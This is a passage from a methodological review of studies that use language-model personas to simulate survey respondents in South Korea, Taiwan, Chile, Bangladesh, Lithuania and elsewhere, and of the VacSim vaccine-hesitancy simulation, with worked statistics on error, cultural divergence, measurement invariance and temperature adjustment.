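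The 31-point error is far larger than the 9 points that would have resulted from guessing an even split on every question. Real Koreans were fairly divided on all eight questions, but the simulated ones were close to unanimous on several. The researchers tried more random sampling, a neutral option and the surveys' original questionnaires with up to nine options, and the error stayed at about 30 points. Five other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, were off by 23 to 31 points. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which may have increased the error, since reasoning had improved Verasight's simulated poll.

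The personas also got differences between groups wrong. On penalties for polluters, 53% of real Koreans aged 60 and over preferred the stricter approach, compared with 49% of those under 30. Among the personas, the figures were 32% and 39%, so the older group was less strict. For that question, the personas matched the real order in 10 of 22 comparisons between groups. Across all eight questions, they did no better than chance, matching the real order in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51, with the rest tied. Among real differences of more than five points, they reversed 19 and matched 14.

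Personas in the same demographic group gave answers that were much too similar. On the original environmental questionnaire, two Korean personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real Koreans matched in the same way.

These results don't show that the method fails because the country is South Korea. Jang and colleagues ran the same kind of test in English with 256 American personas and five questions from Pew surveys, and GPT-6-sol's average error was 33 points. For example, 97% of the simulated Americans took the first position on abortion, compared with 61% of real ones. Guessing an even split would have been off by an average of 12 points on the American questions and 9 on the Korean ones, so the simulation was 21 or 22 points worse than that guess in both countries. The questions differed,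 so this comparison doesn't properly measure the gap between the countries, but it gives no sign that the personas worked better in America.

Another test used records of real people. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated respondents from the first survey in that process, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The six models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%. The models were better at ranking groups, and usually identified the more supportive of two groups when the real difference exceeded five points. This may be because these personas included party, which the personas for the policy questions did not.

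The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six. In the real panel, support for resuming construction barely changed over the three-day session, from 59.3% just before it to 59.2% after. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction. Yet every model could name the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so having the outcome in its training text didn't help a model reproduce it through simulated people.

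### Individual answers in Taiwan and Chile

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict a person's answers to new questions from that person's other answers. "Transfer" in the title means between questions, not countries. The study used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. Each persona contained five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, and three open-weight models predicted the answers to 14 others.

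| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random forest with demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| Logistic regression with demographics only | 47.0% |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 46.6% |

The random forest was trained on about 960 other Taiwanese respondents. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model, Qwen, reached roughly 90% of its accuracy without any such training. This comparison overstates the model's performance, because the prompt included the national results, and picking the most common answer each time would have scored 46.6%. The random forest beat that baseline by 11.7 percentage points and Qwen by 5.5, a little under half as much. A researcher who had no survey would lack both the training data and the national results to put in the prompt.

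Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The language models were right 67% of the time about which party a person thought best at improving welfare, slightly better than the random forest. They were right only 23% of the time about people's views on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, compared with 56% for the random forest.

That question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but it can't explain the whole gap. When people rated a party and a presidential candidate on 11-point scales, the language models trailed by only 9 to 11 points, not 33. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training makes models hedge on a sensitive subject. When they removed that training, Gemma3's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

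The sovereignty question is the most likely example in these studies of a failure caused by a lack of local knowledge, because it has no close equivalent in American or European surveys, but it is only one question. Ku and colleagues call their overall accuracy broadly comparable to English-language findings, but they didn't test the method on a Western survey, and the main English-language study they cite mostly measured other things.

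The Chilean results look much better. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated 1,482 people who had taken a face-to-face survey in August and September 2024. The personas included region, age, sex, education, occupation and similar facts, and half of the runs added political interest and ideology. Four models answered 16 questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each correctly predicted 94.0% of people's answers on trust in political parties, and the researchers call performance on trust questions excellent.

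Three different models with identical scores ought to make a reader suspicious. The study also reports precision, which is the share of the people given a certain answer who really gave it, averaged over the possible answers according to how common each one is. If a model gives everyone the same answer, and a share $p$ of people really hold that view, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p,\qquad \text{precision}=p\times p$$

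because the other answers contribute nothing. With $p=0.940$, precision should be about 0.883, which is exactly the figure for all three models. Trust in Congress shows the same pattern for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with an accuracy of 0.893 and a precision of 0.797. The models almost certainly gave every Chilean the same answer. They were right that Chileans overwhelmingly agree about their parties, which is a real success for a poll. But they told nobody apart, and anyone who knew the majority view could have scored as well.

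Parties were also the only subject on which accuracy exceeded 0.90. For trust in the courts, television and the government, the better models reached an accuracy of around 0.8. In a pilot with 13 models, accuracy on how people rated the country's economy ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Adding political attitudes to the persona raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on that question from 0.53 to 0.55 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.44. Accuracy was even lower on questions about democracy and the economy's future.

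The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between men and women or between urban and rural residents. The simulation was slightly more accurate for people aged 45–59 than for the youngest group. The researchers didn't test differences by education or class, where the American studies found some of the largest errors.

### The quality of answers in Bangladesh

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025), a study from Bangladesh, gave seven models eight personas defined by party, religion or gender. A typical prompt only told the model to answer as, for example, a Muslim from Bangladesh. A sociologist wrote 100 questions on subjects such as the Liberation War of 1971, secularism, land disputes and women in politics, and people who identified with each persona answered the same questions. The study did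 not measure whether personas hold the wrong attitudes outside the West, so it is not further proof that they do.

Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged whether each response fully answered the question. They rated 87% of the human responses as good, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. Jamba did especially badly when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (25%) or a Buddhist (26.7%). People also found the human responses more credible, rating them an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.

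These scores are for explanations, so they don't show what share of Bangladeshis support secularism or whether the models would get that share right. A vivid, well-informed answer can express a view that hardly anyone holds. The simulated answers were also more cheerful than the real ones, with more words like "harmony" and fewer like "corruption". That could distort the simulated opinions about the government, but the study doesn't measure whether it did.

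This study also had no Western comparison. An American who has lived through an event might also write better answers about it than a model with a one-line persona. The result is a good reason not to replace interviews with such personas, since the purpose of an interview is to get detailed answers, but we can't conclude much from it about polls.

### Which studies test transfer

| Study | Where | Same method and questions at home and abroad? |
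|---|---|---|
| *Beyond WEIRD* | US, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Yes |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 64 countries | Yes, for well-being |
| Wang | 30 countries in and around Europe | Yes, but without the US |
| Jang and colleagues | South Korea, US | Same method, different questions |
| *Synthetic Policymaking* | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | No Western country |
| Ku and colleagues | Taiwan | One country |
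| González-Bustamante and colleagues | Chile | One country |
| Prama and colleagues | Bangladesh | One country |
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | US | One country |

Studies that make like-for-like comparisons between countries mostly find that simulations fit Western countries better. In the Gulf study, the fit was moderately worse, but the simulated averages still followed the real ones. The most alarming figures come from studies that covered only one country or, in the Korean case, found about the same error in the US. So there is decent evidence of some gap, but little evidence that the method works in the US and fails badly elsewhere.

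### What a clean test needs

A clean test starts with a method that researchers have fixed in advance. They choose the model, the persona and the wording of the prompt in one country, then apply them elsewhere without further changes. Both countries need good random samples and the same questions, asked at about the same time. The gap is the average difference in error over the $Q$ questions:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(e_{q,\text{abroad}}-e_{q,\text{home}}\right)$$

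Here $e_q$ is the error on question $q$, in percentage points. Using the same questions in both countries removes the effect of some questions being harder everywhere. The number of questions matters as much as the number of people. If the difference in error between the countries has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the margin of error is about 8 points with eight questions and about 3 with 43. The Korean study's eight questions could therefore have been too few to detect a fairly large gap, even if the researchers had asked the same ones in America.

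Even this leaves two explanations, because the second country may simply be harder to simulate. To separate them, researchers would also have to develop the method in the second country and test it in both. Suppose the average errors come out like this:

| | Tested in country A | Tested in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Method developed in A | 4 points | 9 points |
| Method developed in B | 6 points | 8 points |

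The method from country A has an error of 4 points at home and 9 points in country B, a gap of 5 points. A method developed in B still has an error of 8 points there, so 4 points of the gap reflect how hard B is to simulate, and local development would remove only 1. If the local method's error were 4 points, local development would remove the whole gap and would be worth paying for.

Raw accuracy can mislead for another reason, which is that countries differ in how much their people agree. Imagine a model that is right for 70% of people in one country and 60% in another. If the commonest answers would have been right for 65% and 50%, the model gained 5 points over that guess in the first country and 10 in the second, so it was more useful where its accuracy was lower. Chile's 94% is an extreme case. A clean test therefore reports some simple alternatives next to the simulation in *each*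 country:

- the commonest answer for everyone, where the test concerns individuals
- the same model with no persona, and with only the country's name
- the real results from the home country or from neighbouring countries

The home country's results are the hardest of these to dismiss. A company that developed its method on an American survey already has that survey's results. If they predict Saudi opinion better than the simulated Saudis do, the personas have failed to provide what the customer wanted.

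The language of the prompt can change the answers, so researchers can run the simulation in both the local language and English and report the two results separately. They also have to check that the translated questions measure the same thing. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns in its audit of Lithuanian answers that scores from two language versions may not be comparable. The survey results should also be newer than the model's training text. Otherwise, that text may contain more about the American results than about the others, and the model's apparently better understanding of Americans could partly be memorization.

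Comparing two countries can measure the gap between them, but it can't show that the gap exists because one is non-Western. Saudi Arabia and the US also differ in language, religion, wealth, political system and the amount of text about them online. Only a test with many countries can show which of these differences is associated with larger errors. Cao and colleagues came close to such a test by using held-out countries, but they tested fine-tuned models rather than personas.

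Several recent projects have parts of a cross-country test. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, simulated survey experiments on family ideals that had 5,186 real participants in China and 5,906 in the US. They gave the models the original texts and rating instructions, built the personas from real profiles, and ran DeepSeek in English and Chinese. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* uses simulated people to repeat the Global Preference Survey, which measures six economic preferences in nationally representative samples from many countries. For political and social attitudes, Jang and colleagues already have Korean and American personas that work with current models. They lack a shared questionnaire, but the World Values Survey has asked both publics the same questions.

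## Are differences between countries kept, shrunk or exaggerated?

A simulation can come fairly close to the real answers in every country and still miss the differences between countries, because simulation errors are often larger than those differences. Chae and colleagues compared real and simulated answers to six WVS questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, abortion and national pride, in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. On mean Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a common measure of fit where 0 is a perfect match, the best of the 12 simulations in the study scored 0.085. A simulation that ignored nationality and gave every country the six-country average would score 0.022. It would fit the real answers better than all 12, but it would be useless for deciding in which country to launch a campaign.

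### A measure of the differences themselves

In September 2026, Chae and colleagues proposed Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP), which compares the size of real and simulated differences directly. It takes four steps:

1. For each question, average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight.
2. Calculate the JSD of each country's distribution from that average.
3. Take the mean over all countries and questions.
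4. Do this for both the simulated and the real answers, and divide the simulated mean by the real one.

A CDP of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. A lower figure means that the simulation shrinks the differences (flattening), and a higher one means that it exaggerates them (caricature).

Suppose 80% of people in country A and 20% in country B answer yes to a question. The average is 50%, and each country's JSD from it is 0.073. If a simulation gives 55% for A and 45% for B, the average is still 50%, but each country's JSD falls to 0.0018. The CDP is therefore about 2.5% (0.0018 / 0.073).

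That figure overstates the loss, since the gap between the countries shrank from 60 points to 10, a sixth of its real size. For modest differences, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the difference, so a CDP of 25% means differences are about half as large as they should be. Chae and colleagues' check fits this rule. When they shrank the real national differences on the WVS questions by a fifth, the CDP fell to 62%, and when they enlarged the differences by half, it rose to 254%.

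CDP also doesn't measure the direction of a difference. If the simulation swaps the countries and gives 20% for A and 80% for B, the CDP is 100%, although both figures are wrong by 60 points. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest also checking whether the simulation puts the countries in the right order.

### Detailed personas and flattening

One of the methods they tested imitates DeepPersona, a system for writing very detailed personas. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built DeepPersona from about 62,000 exchanges between users and chatbots in which knowing more about the user would improve the reply. A language model extracted the relevant personal attributes and arranged them in a tree with 8,496 entries, from broad headings such as health to details such as being vegan.

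To create a persona, the system draws facts such as age, occupation and location from prepared tables, because a model that generates these itself tends to produce the same mainstream types. The model then generates the persona's values and attitude to life, writes one to three life stories, and derives interests from them. Finally, the system selects more attributes from the tree, mostly ones close to the persona's core traits but some unrelated to them, and the model fills these in one at a time, based on the profile so far. A finished persona has around 200 attributes.

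Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested these personas on the same six WVS questions and countries, with 100 simulated people in each. The average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 32% lower than for a prompt that only named the country. Compared with OpenCharacter, another method that writes character profiles, it was 13% lower. They concluded that detail makes simulations more culturally authentic, but they scored each country separately and didn't measure whether the differences between countries survived. (Their personality test is harder to rely on. It gives Argentina and India identical errors to three decimals on all four measures, which suggests a mistake in the data or the table.)

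Chae and colleagues used four open-weight models and three kinds of persona to measure differences between countries on the WVS questions and on a personality test in Argentina, Australia and India. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models. "PersonaHub-style" personas are characters that a model expanded from one-line sketches.

| Persona | JSD, values | CDP, values | JSD, personality | CDP, personality |
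|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% | 0.343 | 501% |
| PersonaHub-style | 0.123 | 61% | 0.173 | 48% |
| DeepPersona-style | 0.085 | 27% | 0.140 | 31% |

Results for the other models were similar. DeepPersona-style personas had the best fit (lowest JSD) in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they shrank the differences between countries most in all eight, with a CDP between 14% and 59%. Naming only the country gave a CDP between 184% and 501%. A team that chose its method by fit alone would usually have picked the one that shrank national differences most.

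Even the 31% in the table may overstate how much of the difference between countries the DeepPersona-style personas kept. Random samples from the same population usually differ slightly, so some divergence would appear even if the simulated countries were identical. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could produce a CDP of up to about 34% on the personality test, where the real countries hardly differ. This assumes 300 simulated people in each of three countries and a five-point scale. Three of the four models scored between 31% and 35%, so nationality may have made no difference to their answers.

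This doesn't show that the original DeepPersona flattens countries to the same extent. Chae and colleagues' version has about 30 attributes instead of 200, and because it uses one list for every country, a simulated Kenyan is as likely to have no religion as a simulated German. In the original, the model is given the person's location when it fills in their beliefs, which could preserve more of the differences between countries. Testing this would require running the full system and calculating its CDP, ideally with larger models and prompts in languages other than English.

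A good CDP can also hide errors. With Gemma-3-4B, PersonaHub-style personas had a CDP of 99% on the WVS questions, but a JSD of 0.331, far worse than in most other simulations. The 99% was also an average of opposite errors. Kenya differed from the other countries almost twice as much as it should have, while Australia and India differed less than half as much as they should have.

### Why naming the country exaggerates differences

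In the country-only method, all 300 simulated people in a country receive the same short prompt. They differ only through randomness in the model's output, so most of them tend to give the same answer. This can turn a modest difference between two countries into a nearly complete one, as with groups of Americans.

Abels and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they named a country in the prompt, the simulated answers moved towards that country's real position on the cultural map but stopped short of it. Both results can be true, because Abels and colleagues looked at average positions, while CDP compares whole distributions. Suppose real people in two countries rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, with averages of 3 and 8 and a wide spread of answers in each country. In a simulation, everyone in the first country answers 5 and everyone in the second answers 7. The gap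 between the averages has shrunk from 5 points to 2, which is flattening if we compare averages. But the two simulated populations have no answer in common, so the CDP is above 100%, which is caricature if we compare distributions.

Studies using other measures mostly report that models shrink the differences between countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports this across 12 World Values Survey countries, even with personas that specified people's values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understate how much societies differ in what everyday behaviour they consider acceptable, and are much less accurate across societies than within them.

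Prompting in the local language made the simulated societies more different and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall. To test whether the added differences matched the surveyed ones, the researchers combined four societies with four languages. In two models, the added variation followed the surveyed differences more closely than the variation under English prompting did, but in two others it didn't. CDP would rise in either case, so a researcher who switches languages and sees the countries move apart can't assume that the simulation has improved.

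### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing

All of these comparisons assume that an answer means the same thing in each population. Researchers often measure a trait, such as work engagement, by combining the answers to several questions. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same trait in the same way in two groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that comparing scores between people and language models requires measurement invariance just as much as comparing two countries does.

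A simple model of one person's answer to question $i$ is

$$x_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\,\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_i$ is the starting level of the answer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. Suppose workers in two countries are equally engaged, but those in one country consider it boastful to say they are proud of their work. Their $\tau$ for that question is lower, so they score lower on engagement.

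*Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit from August 2026, looked for this kind of problem in simulated Lithuanians. It used real data from 263 employees who answered 68 questions about their work in 2020. The researchers gave 37 AI models 11-fact profiles of 100 of these people and had the models fill in the questionnaires in Lithuanian. They tried to test invariance formally, but the statistical models didn't converge reliably with so few respondents. Instead, they measured how closely the way questions grouped together in the simulated answers matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is an identical pattern. They also shuffled the questions to see how much similarity would arise by chance.

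| Questionnaire | Similarity to real pattern | Similarity by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

On the work performance questionnaire, the only models that didn't beat chance were the seven that gave no usable result, so the simulated answers seem to reflect the same structure as the real ones. The similarity is higher for work engagement, but most of it would have arisen by chance.

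The language of the questionnaire also affected the answers. When 30 of the same personas answered in English instead of Lithuanian, the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeated runs in one language. If Lithuanian personas are questioned in Lithuanian and British personas in English, part of the difference between the countries could therefore come from the language.

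The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for overall similarity to the real data. A statistical generator scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89. The generator was fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, and the language models had no such local data, but its result shows that a fairly high score doesn't require any understanding of Lithuanian workplaces. The audit also tested seven chains of cause and effect for which the human data gave no clear evidence, and the combined simulated answers appeared to confirm four of them.

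Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, 2025) ran complete formal tests of invariance, comparing real British samples of about 300 people with samples simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The questionnaires covered perceptions of climate change, confidence with computers, shame about using AI, and anxiety about AI. Invariance has four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

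| Level | What must be the same | What it allows researchers to compare | Studies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which trait | The structure of the questionnaire | 3 of 4 |
| Metric | Also $\lambda$ | How much the trait varies | 2 of 4, and 1 partly |
| Scalar | Also $\tau$ | Average levels of the trait | 2 of 4 |
| Residual | Also the spread of $\varepsilon$ | Raw scores | 0 of 4 |

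The two studies that passed the scalar test used new questionnaires, which the researchers had developed from simulated answers before giving them to people. Both existing questionnaires failed the test, so they could not be used to validly compare the average trait levels of real and simulated people. In all four studies, the simulated scores had the wrong spread.

### Agreement between simulated nations

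*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, October 2026) reported "exceptionally strong" measurement invariance across six simulated nations. The benchmark follows 300 simulated employees through six working days. At the end of each day, a model rates each employee's work engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety (confidence that colleagues will tolerate risks such as admitting a mistake). To simulate each nation, Vaid and Whillans adjusted the employees' personality traits based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on dimensions such as acceptance of hierarchy. The correlations between the four ratings differed from those in the original simulation by an average of only 0.014 to 0.038.

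This result is weaker than it sounds because the test compared simulations with each other, not with surveyed people from any of the six nations. It showed that four ratings were related in much the same way under each nationality, but each state had only one rating, so it couldn't show whether several questions measure the same trait. A model that gave the same answers for every nationality would have passed perfectly, and the larger of two Gemma models did barely distinguish the cultures, though the smaller one distinguished them strongly.

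Vaid and Whillans also found that up to 75% of the simulated differences between nations were in the direction that Hofstede's work predicts. But they had used that work to set the personalities, so some of this agreement was built in.

Vaid and Whillans's comparison with published research on people is more informative. Few of the 34 models they analysed reproduced the human correlations between the four states, although the researchers treat those human figures as provisional. The simulated correlations can therefore be stable across countries without matching those found in people.

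Cipriani and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. In their climate study, simulated men and women matched each other at the configural level and partly at the metric level, but the simulated sample as a whole failed even the configural test against real people. Agreement between models isn't good evidence that they match real people either. In the Lithuanian audit, the models resembled one another (0.73 on average) about as much as the typical model resembled the real employees (0.71). The averaged answers of all 37 models scored 0.56, lower than the worst single model.

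Agreement among simulations is still useful for checking that a change of nationality hasn't disrupted the rest of the persona. To learn whether this agreement reflects anything about real people, researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to real samples in at least two of the nations. They would then have to test each simulated sample against the real sample from its country, and the real samples against each other. If the questionnaire works differently for real people in the two countries, a simulation that shows perfect invariance between them is wrong.

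## Do simulated societies hold the public's views on vaccines and health?

Health departments can rarely test a vaccine mandate in one half of a country and gift cards in the other, and opinion shifts over months as people follow the news and talk to each other. A society of generative agents could let them compare policies before choosing one. But the agents would have to start with roughly the public's views on vaccines and change them for roughly the same reasons the public does. Researchers have tested the first requirement much more than the second.

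### How VacSim works

Hou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, built VacSim to study vaccine hesitancy, which means delaying or refusing an available vaccine. VacSim has 100 agents, each with an age, gender, race, education, occupation, party and religion. The shares for party and religion came from Gallup polls, and most of the others came from a US survey that gathered 13 million responses through Facebook between January 2021 and February 2022.

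The researchers drew each attribute separately, from its own total, so some agents have unlikely combinations of attributes, as Sun and colleagues' simulated voters did. One is an 83-year-old Republican atheist with a professional degree. Another problem is that 43% of agents are "unemployed", which is far above the American unemployment rate at any point in the pandemic and presumably includes retired people, students and carers. The label can affect the answers. One agent explained its distrust of authority by describing itself as "an unemployed Christian with less than a high school education".

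Before the simulation starts, a small model writes 10,000 short news articles about the benefits of vaccines, concerns about them, and how much or little the disease disrupts daily life. The agents also look through each other's profiles and choose whom to follow. Each step then represents a week, in which every agent does the following:

1. It reads three news articles and receives the current rate of emergency visits for COVID-19.
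2. It reads about the government's vaccine policy, if there is one.
3. It reads three messages from other agents and posts one of its own.
4. It answers whether it would get vaccinated if someone offered it a vaccine today, from 1 ("No, definitely not") to 4 ("Yes, definitely").

Answers of 1 or 2 count as hesitant.

After reading something, an agent writes down short lessons and rates the importance of each from 0 to 1. When it later gives its attitude, the prompt contains only its persona and the five lessons with the highest salience:

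$$\text{salience}=\text{importance}+0.995^{\,\text{age of the lesson in weeks}}$$

A lesson's score falls by less than 0.1 in 20 weeks, so one that an agent first rated 0.9 will still narrowly outrank a new one rated 0.8. Agents therefore barely forget, and their own importance ratings largely determine what they remember. The news feed also favours articles that resemble an agent's earlier messages, so a sceptical agent will tend to see more sceptical news. This may be realistic, but it means that some of the polarisation in VacSim comes from the simulation's design.

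Hou and colleagues tested three policies at two strengths:

| Policy | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $10 for a first dose, while supplies last | $50 for getting a first dose or driving someone to get one |
| Community volunteers | Untrained volunteers with general information | Trained volunteers who run workshops and answer questions |
| Mandate | A recommendation with little enforcement | A strict requirement for work, school, public venues and transport |

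The agents' attitudes changed abruptly at the start of a run, so the researchers let five weeks pass before introducing a policy.

### The starting level of hesitancy

In the real survey, 45% of people were hesitant at the start. Hou and colleagues adjusted each model's answers to bring simulated hesitancy after the five weeks without a policy as close to 45% as they could. The average error was only 0.6 percentage points for the best models, Llama-3.1, Phi and Qwen-2.5. Chance alone could easily produce a larger error in five runs of 100 agents, so a little luck was probably involved. Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o mini stayed more than 20 points away. The researchers suspect that both had learned to favour vaccination in training. The next section discusses the causes of this tendency.

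The good matches also depended heavily on the prompt. In early tests, models with safety training leaned towards vaccination and quickly gave in to pro-vaccine arguments, so Hou and colleagues wrote long instructions that encouraged agents to be stubborn or distrustful when that suited the persona. They also told the agents that Black Americans are slightly more hesitant than white Americans, that Asian Americans are the least hesitant, and that hesitancy falls with education. If the simulated groups then differ in these ways, that isn't evidence that the model understands them.

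The same prompt affects the policy results. It tells agents to trust government policies and to move probability towards "Yes, definitely" when they see one. It also tells them to become more certain over time, either for or against. If the simulated society becomes less hesitant after a new policy, or more divided over the weeks, the agents may simply be following instructions.

Some of the published prompts also seem to contain mistakes. In one example, meant to show agents how to format their answers, the person refuses the vaccine but gives an 80% probability to definitely getting it. The sample articles for two kinds of news also appear to have been swapped. Those meant to show that life is unaffected include reports of rising hospital admissions and heart damage, while those meant to show harm to daily life include reports of the very low risk to children. If the experiments used the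 prompts as published, the mistake in the formatting example, rather than the models' training, could explain part of the lean towards vaccination.

### What the temperature adjustment does

To bring hesitancy closer to 45%, Hou and colleagues asked each agent for a probability for every answer, changed these probabilities with a temperature setting, and drew the agent's answer from the result:

$$\tilde P_i=\frac{P_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{4}P_k^{1/T}}$$

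Here $P_i$ is the agent's own probability for answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each model, the researchers tried six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one that came closest to the survey.

Their example of a pro-vaccine agent gives the four answers probabilities of [0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.45]. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each number, which gives 0.316, 0.316, 0.592 and 0.671. Dividing each by their sum, 1.895, gives new probabilities of about [0.17, 0.17, 0.31, 0.35]. The agent's chance of giving a hesitant answer rises from 20% to 33%.

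The order of the answers stays the same, because the larger of two numbers also has the larger root, so "Yes, definitely" is still this agent's most likely answer. As the temperature keeps rising, the four probabilities approach 25% each. Hesitancy then approaches 50%, whatever the agent's view of vaccines, because two of the four answers count as hesitant. If three did, it would approach 75%.

A researcher can therefore match a national total without making any agent more realistic. In a society of 100 agents like the one above, about 33 would give a hesitant answer in any week at a temperature of 2. None of them would have a new reason to hesitate, and a different 33 might hesitate the following week. Abels and colleagues avoided this by keeping the average answer fixed, while rectification uses real answers to set the size of the correction.

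Raising the temperature also shrinks differences between groups. Suppose half of the agents have the probabilities above and the other half have the reverse, [0.45, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1]. Hesitancy is 20% in one group and 80% in the other. At a temperature of 2, the rates become 33% and 67%, so the gap falls from 60 points to 33 while overall hesitancy stays at 50%.

The temperature also changes how well a policy appears to work. In the following invented example, a policy moves every agent from [0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.45] to [0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.65].

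| Temperature | Hesitant before | Hesitant after | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 33.4% | 25.5% | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 46.6% | 44.8% | 1.8 points |

The agents react to the policy the same way in every row, but a researcher who chose the temperature to match the starting level would also have unintentionally chosen the size of the effect.

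A higher temperature can't change a probability of zero. The prompt gives [0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 0.7] as a suitable answer for someone confident about the vaccine, and an agent that copies it won't give a hesitant answer at any temperature. If many agents powered by Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o mini answered like this, it would help explain why the adjustment couldn't bring them near 45%.

Hou and colleagues recognise that high temperatures make agents' attitudes less representative of their personas. They had GPT-4o rate the quality of the agents' answers, and suspect that high temperatures caused some of the low ratings. They also say extreme temperatures are a likely reason several models failed their later tests.

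### VacSim's best results

With four of the models, strong policies reduced hesitancy by at least two points more than weak ones. With three others (Phi, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku), some policies made the agents more hesitant, and Hou and colleagues dropped these models. Phi had matched the real starting level of hesitancy as closely as any model, but that evidently didn't make its agents react sensibly to a policy.

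VacSim is best known for tracking American vaccine hesitancy with an average error of 2.82 points. Hou and colleagues used Llama-3.1 to simulate 35 weeks under several strong policies, and 2.82 points is the error of the curve closest to the real survey results. They could identify that curve only because they already had those results. A health department forecasting the next 35 weeks would have several curves and no way to know which one to use.

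The match is weaker evidence for other reasons too. The researchers had set the temperature using the starting level from the same survey, so the curve began in about the right place. Each simulated society had one policy, while the US had a mixture. It would also help to compare the simulation with a simple trend line fitted to the first few weeks of real data. If the line predicted the rest as well, the agents, news and messages would have added nothing to the forecast.

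For another test, 18 university researchers with training in public health or policy ranked the six policies. Hou and colleagues compared the researchers' combined ranking with the simulated one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Llama-3.1 scored 0.733 and Qwen-2.5 scored 0.690, both with a p-value of 0.056. Hou and colleagues call these results significant, although the p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

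Six policies have 720 possible orders. Of these, 20 agree with the experts at least as well as Llama-3.1's order does, and another 20 disagree just as strongly, so Llama-3.1's p-value is 40 out of 720, or 0.056. With only six policies, even quite good agreement can be luck. The other two models in the comparison scored 0.333 and 0.276.

Much of the agreement also comes from ranking strong policies above weak ones. A ranking that tied the three strong policies for first place and the three weak ones for last would score 0.60. The agents may have seen these labels, since one mentions "the government's weak policy" when explaining its attitude. The experts also judged feasibility and public acceptance as well as expected results, whereas the simulation ranked policies only by how much they reduced hesitancy. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that VacSim's ranking matches the experts'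 expectations, not that either ranking is correct.

Hou and colleagues present VacSim as an early exploration and say it shouldn't guide policy. The models that did best are small and now old, so a current model might need less prompting and a milder temperature. A good match with the starting total wouldn't be enough to show this, though, because the temperature can produce that match even with a poor model.

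### Vaccine intentions during 2020

A simpler test leaves out the news and messages and compares how often simulated and real individuals intend to get vaccinated. *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues, 2025) used the Understanding America Study, a large panel whose members reported throughout 2020 how likely they were to get a coronavirus vaccine once one was available. Four small open-weight models answered as personas with an age, gender, race, education, income and level of worry. The prompt also described the state of the pandemic in each quarter of the year.

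| Period in 2020 | Hesitant in the real survey | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
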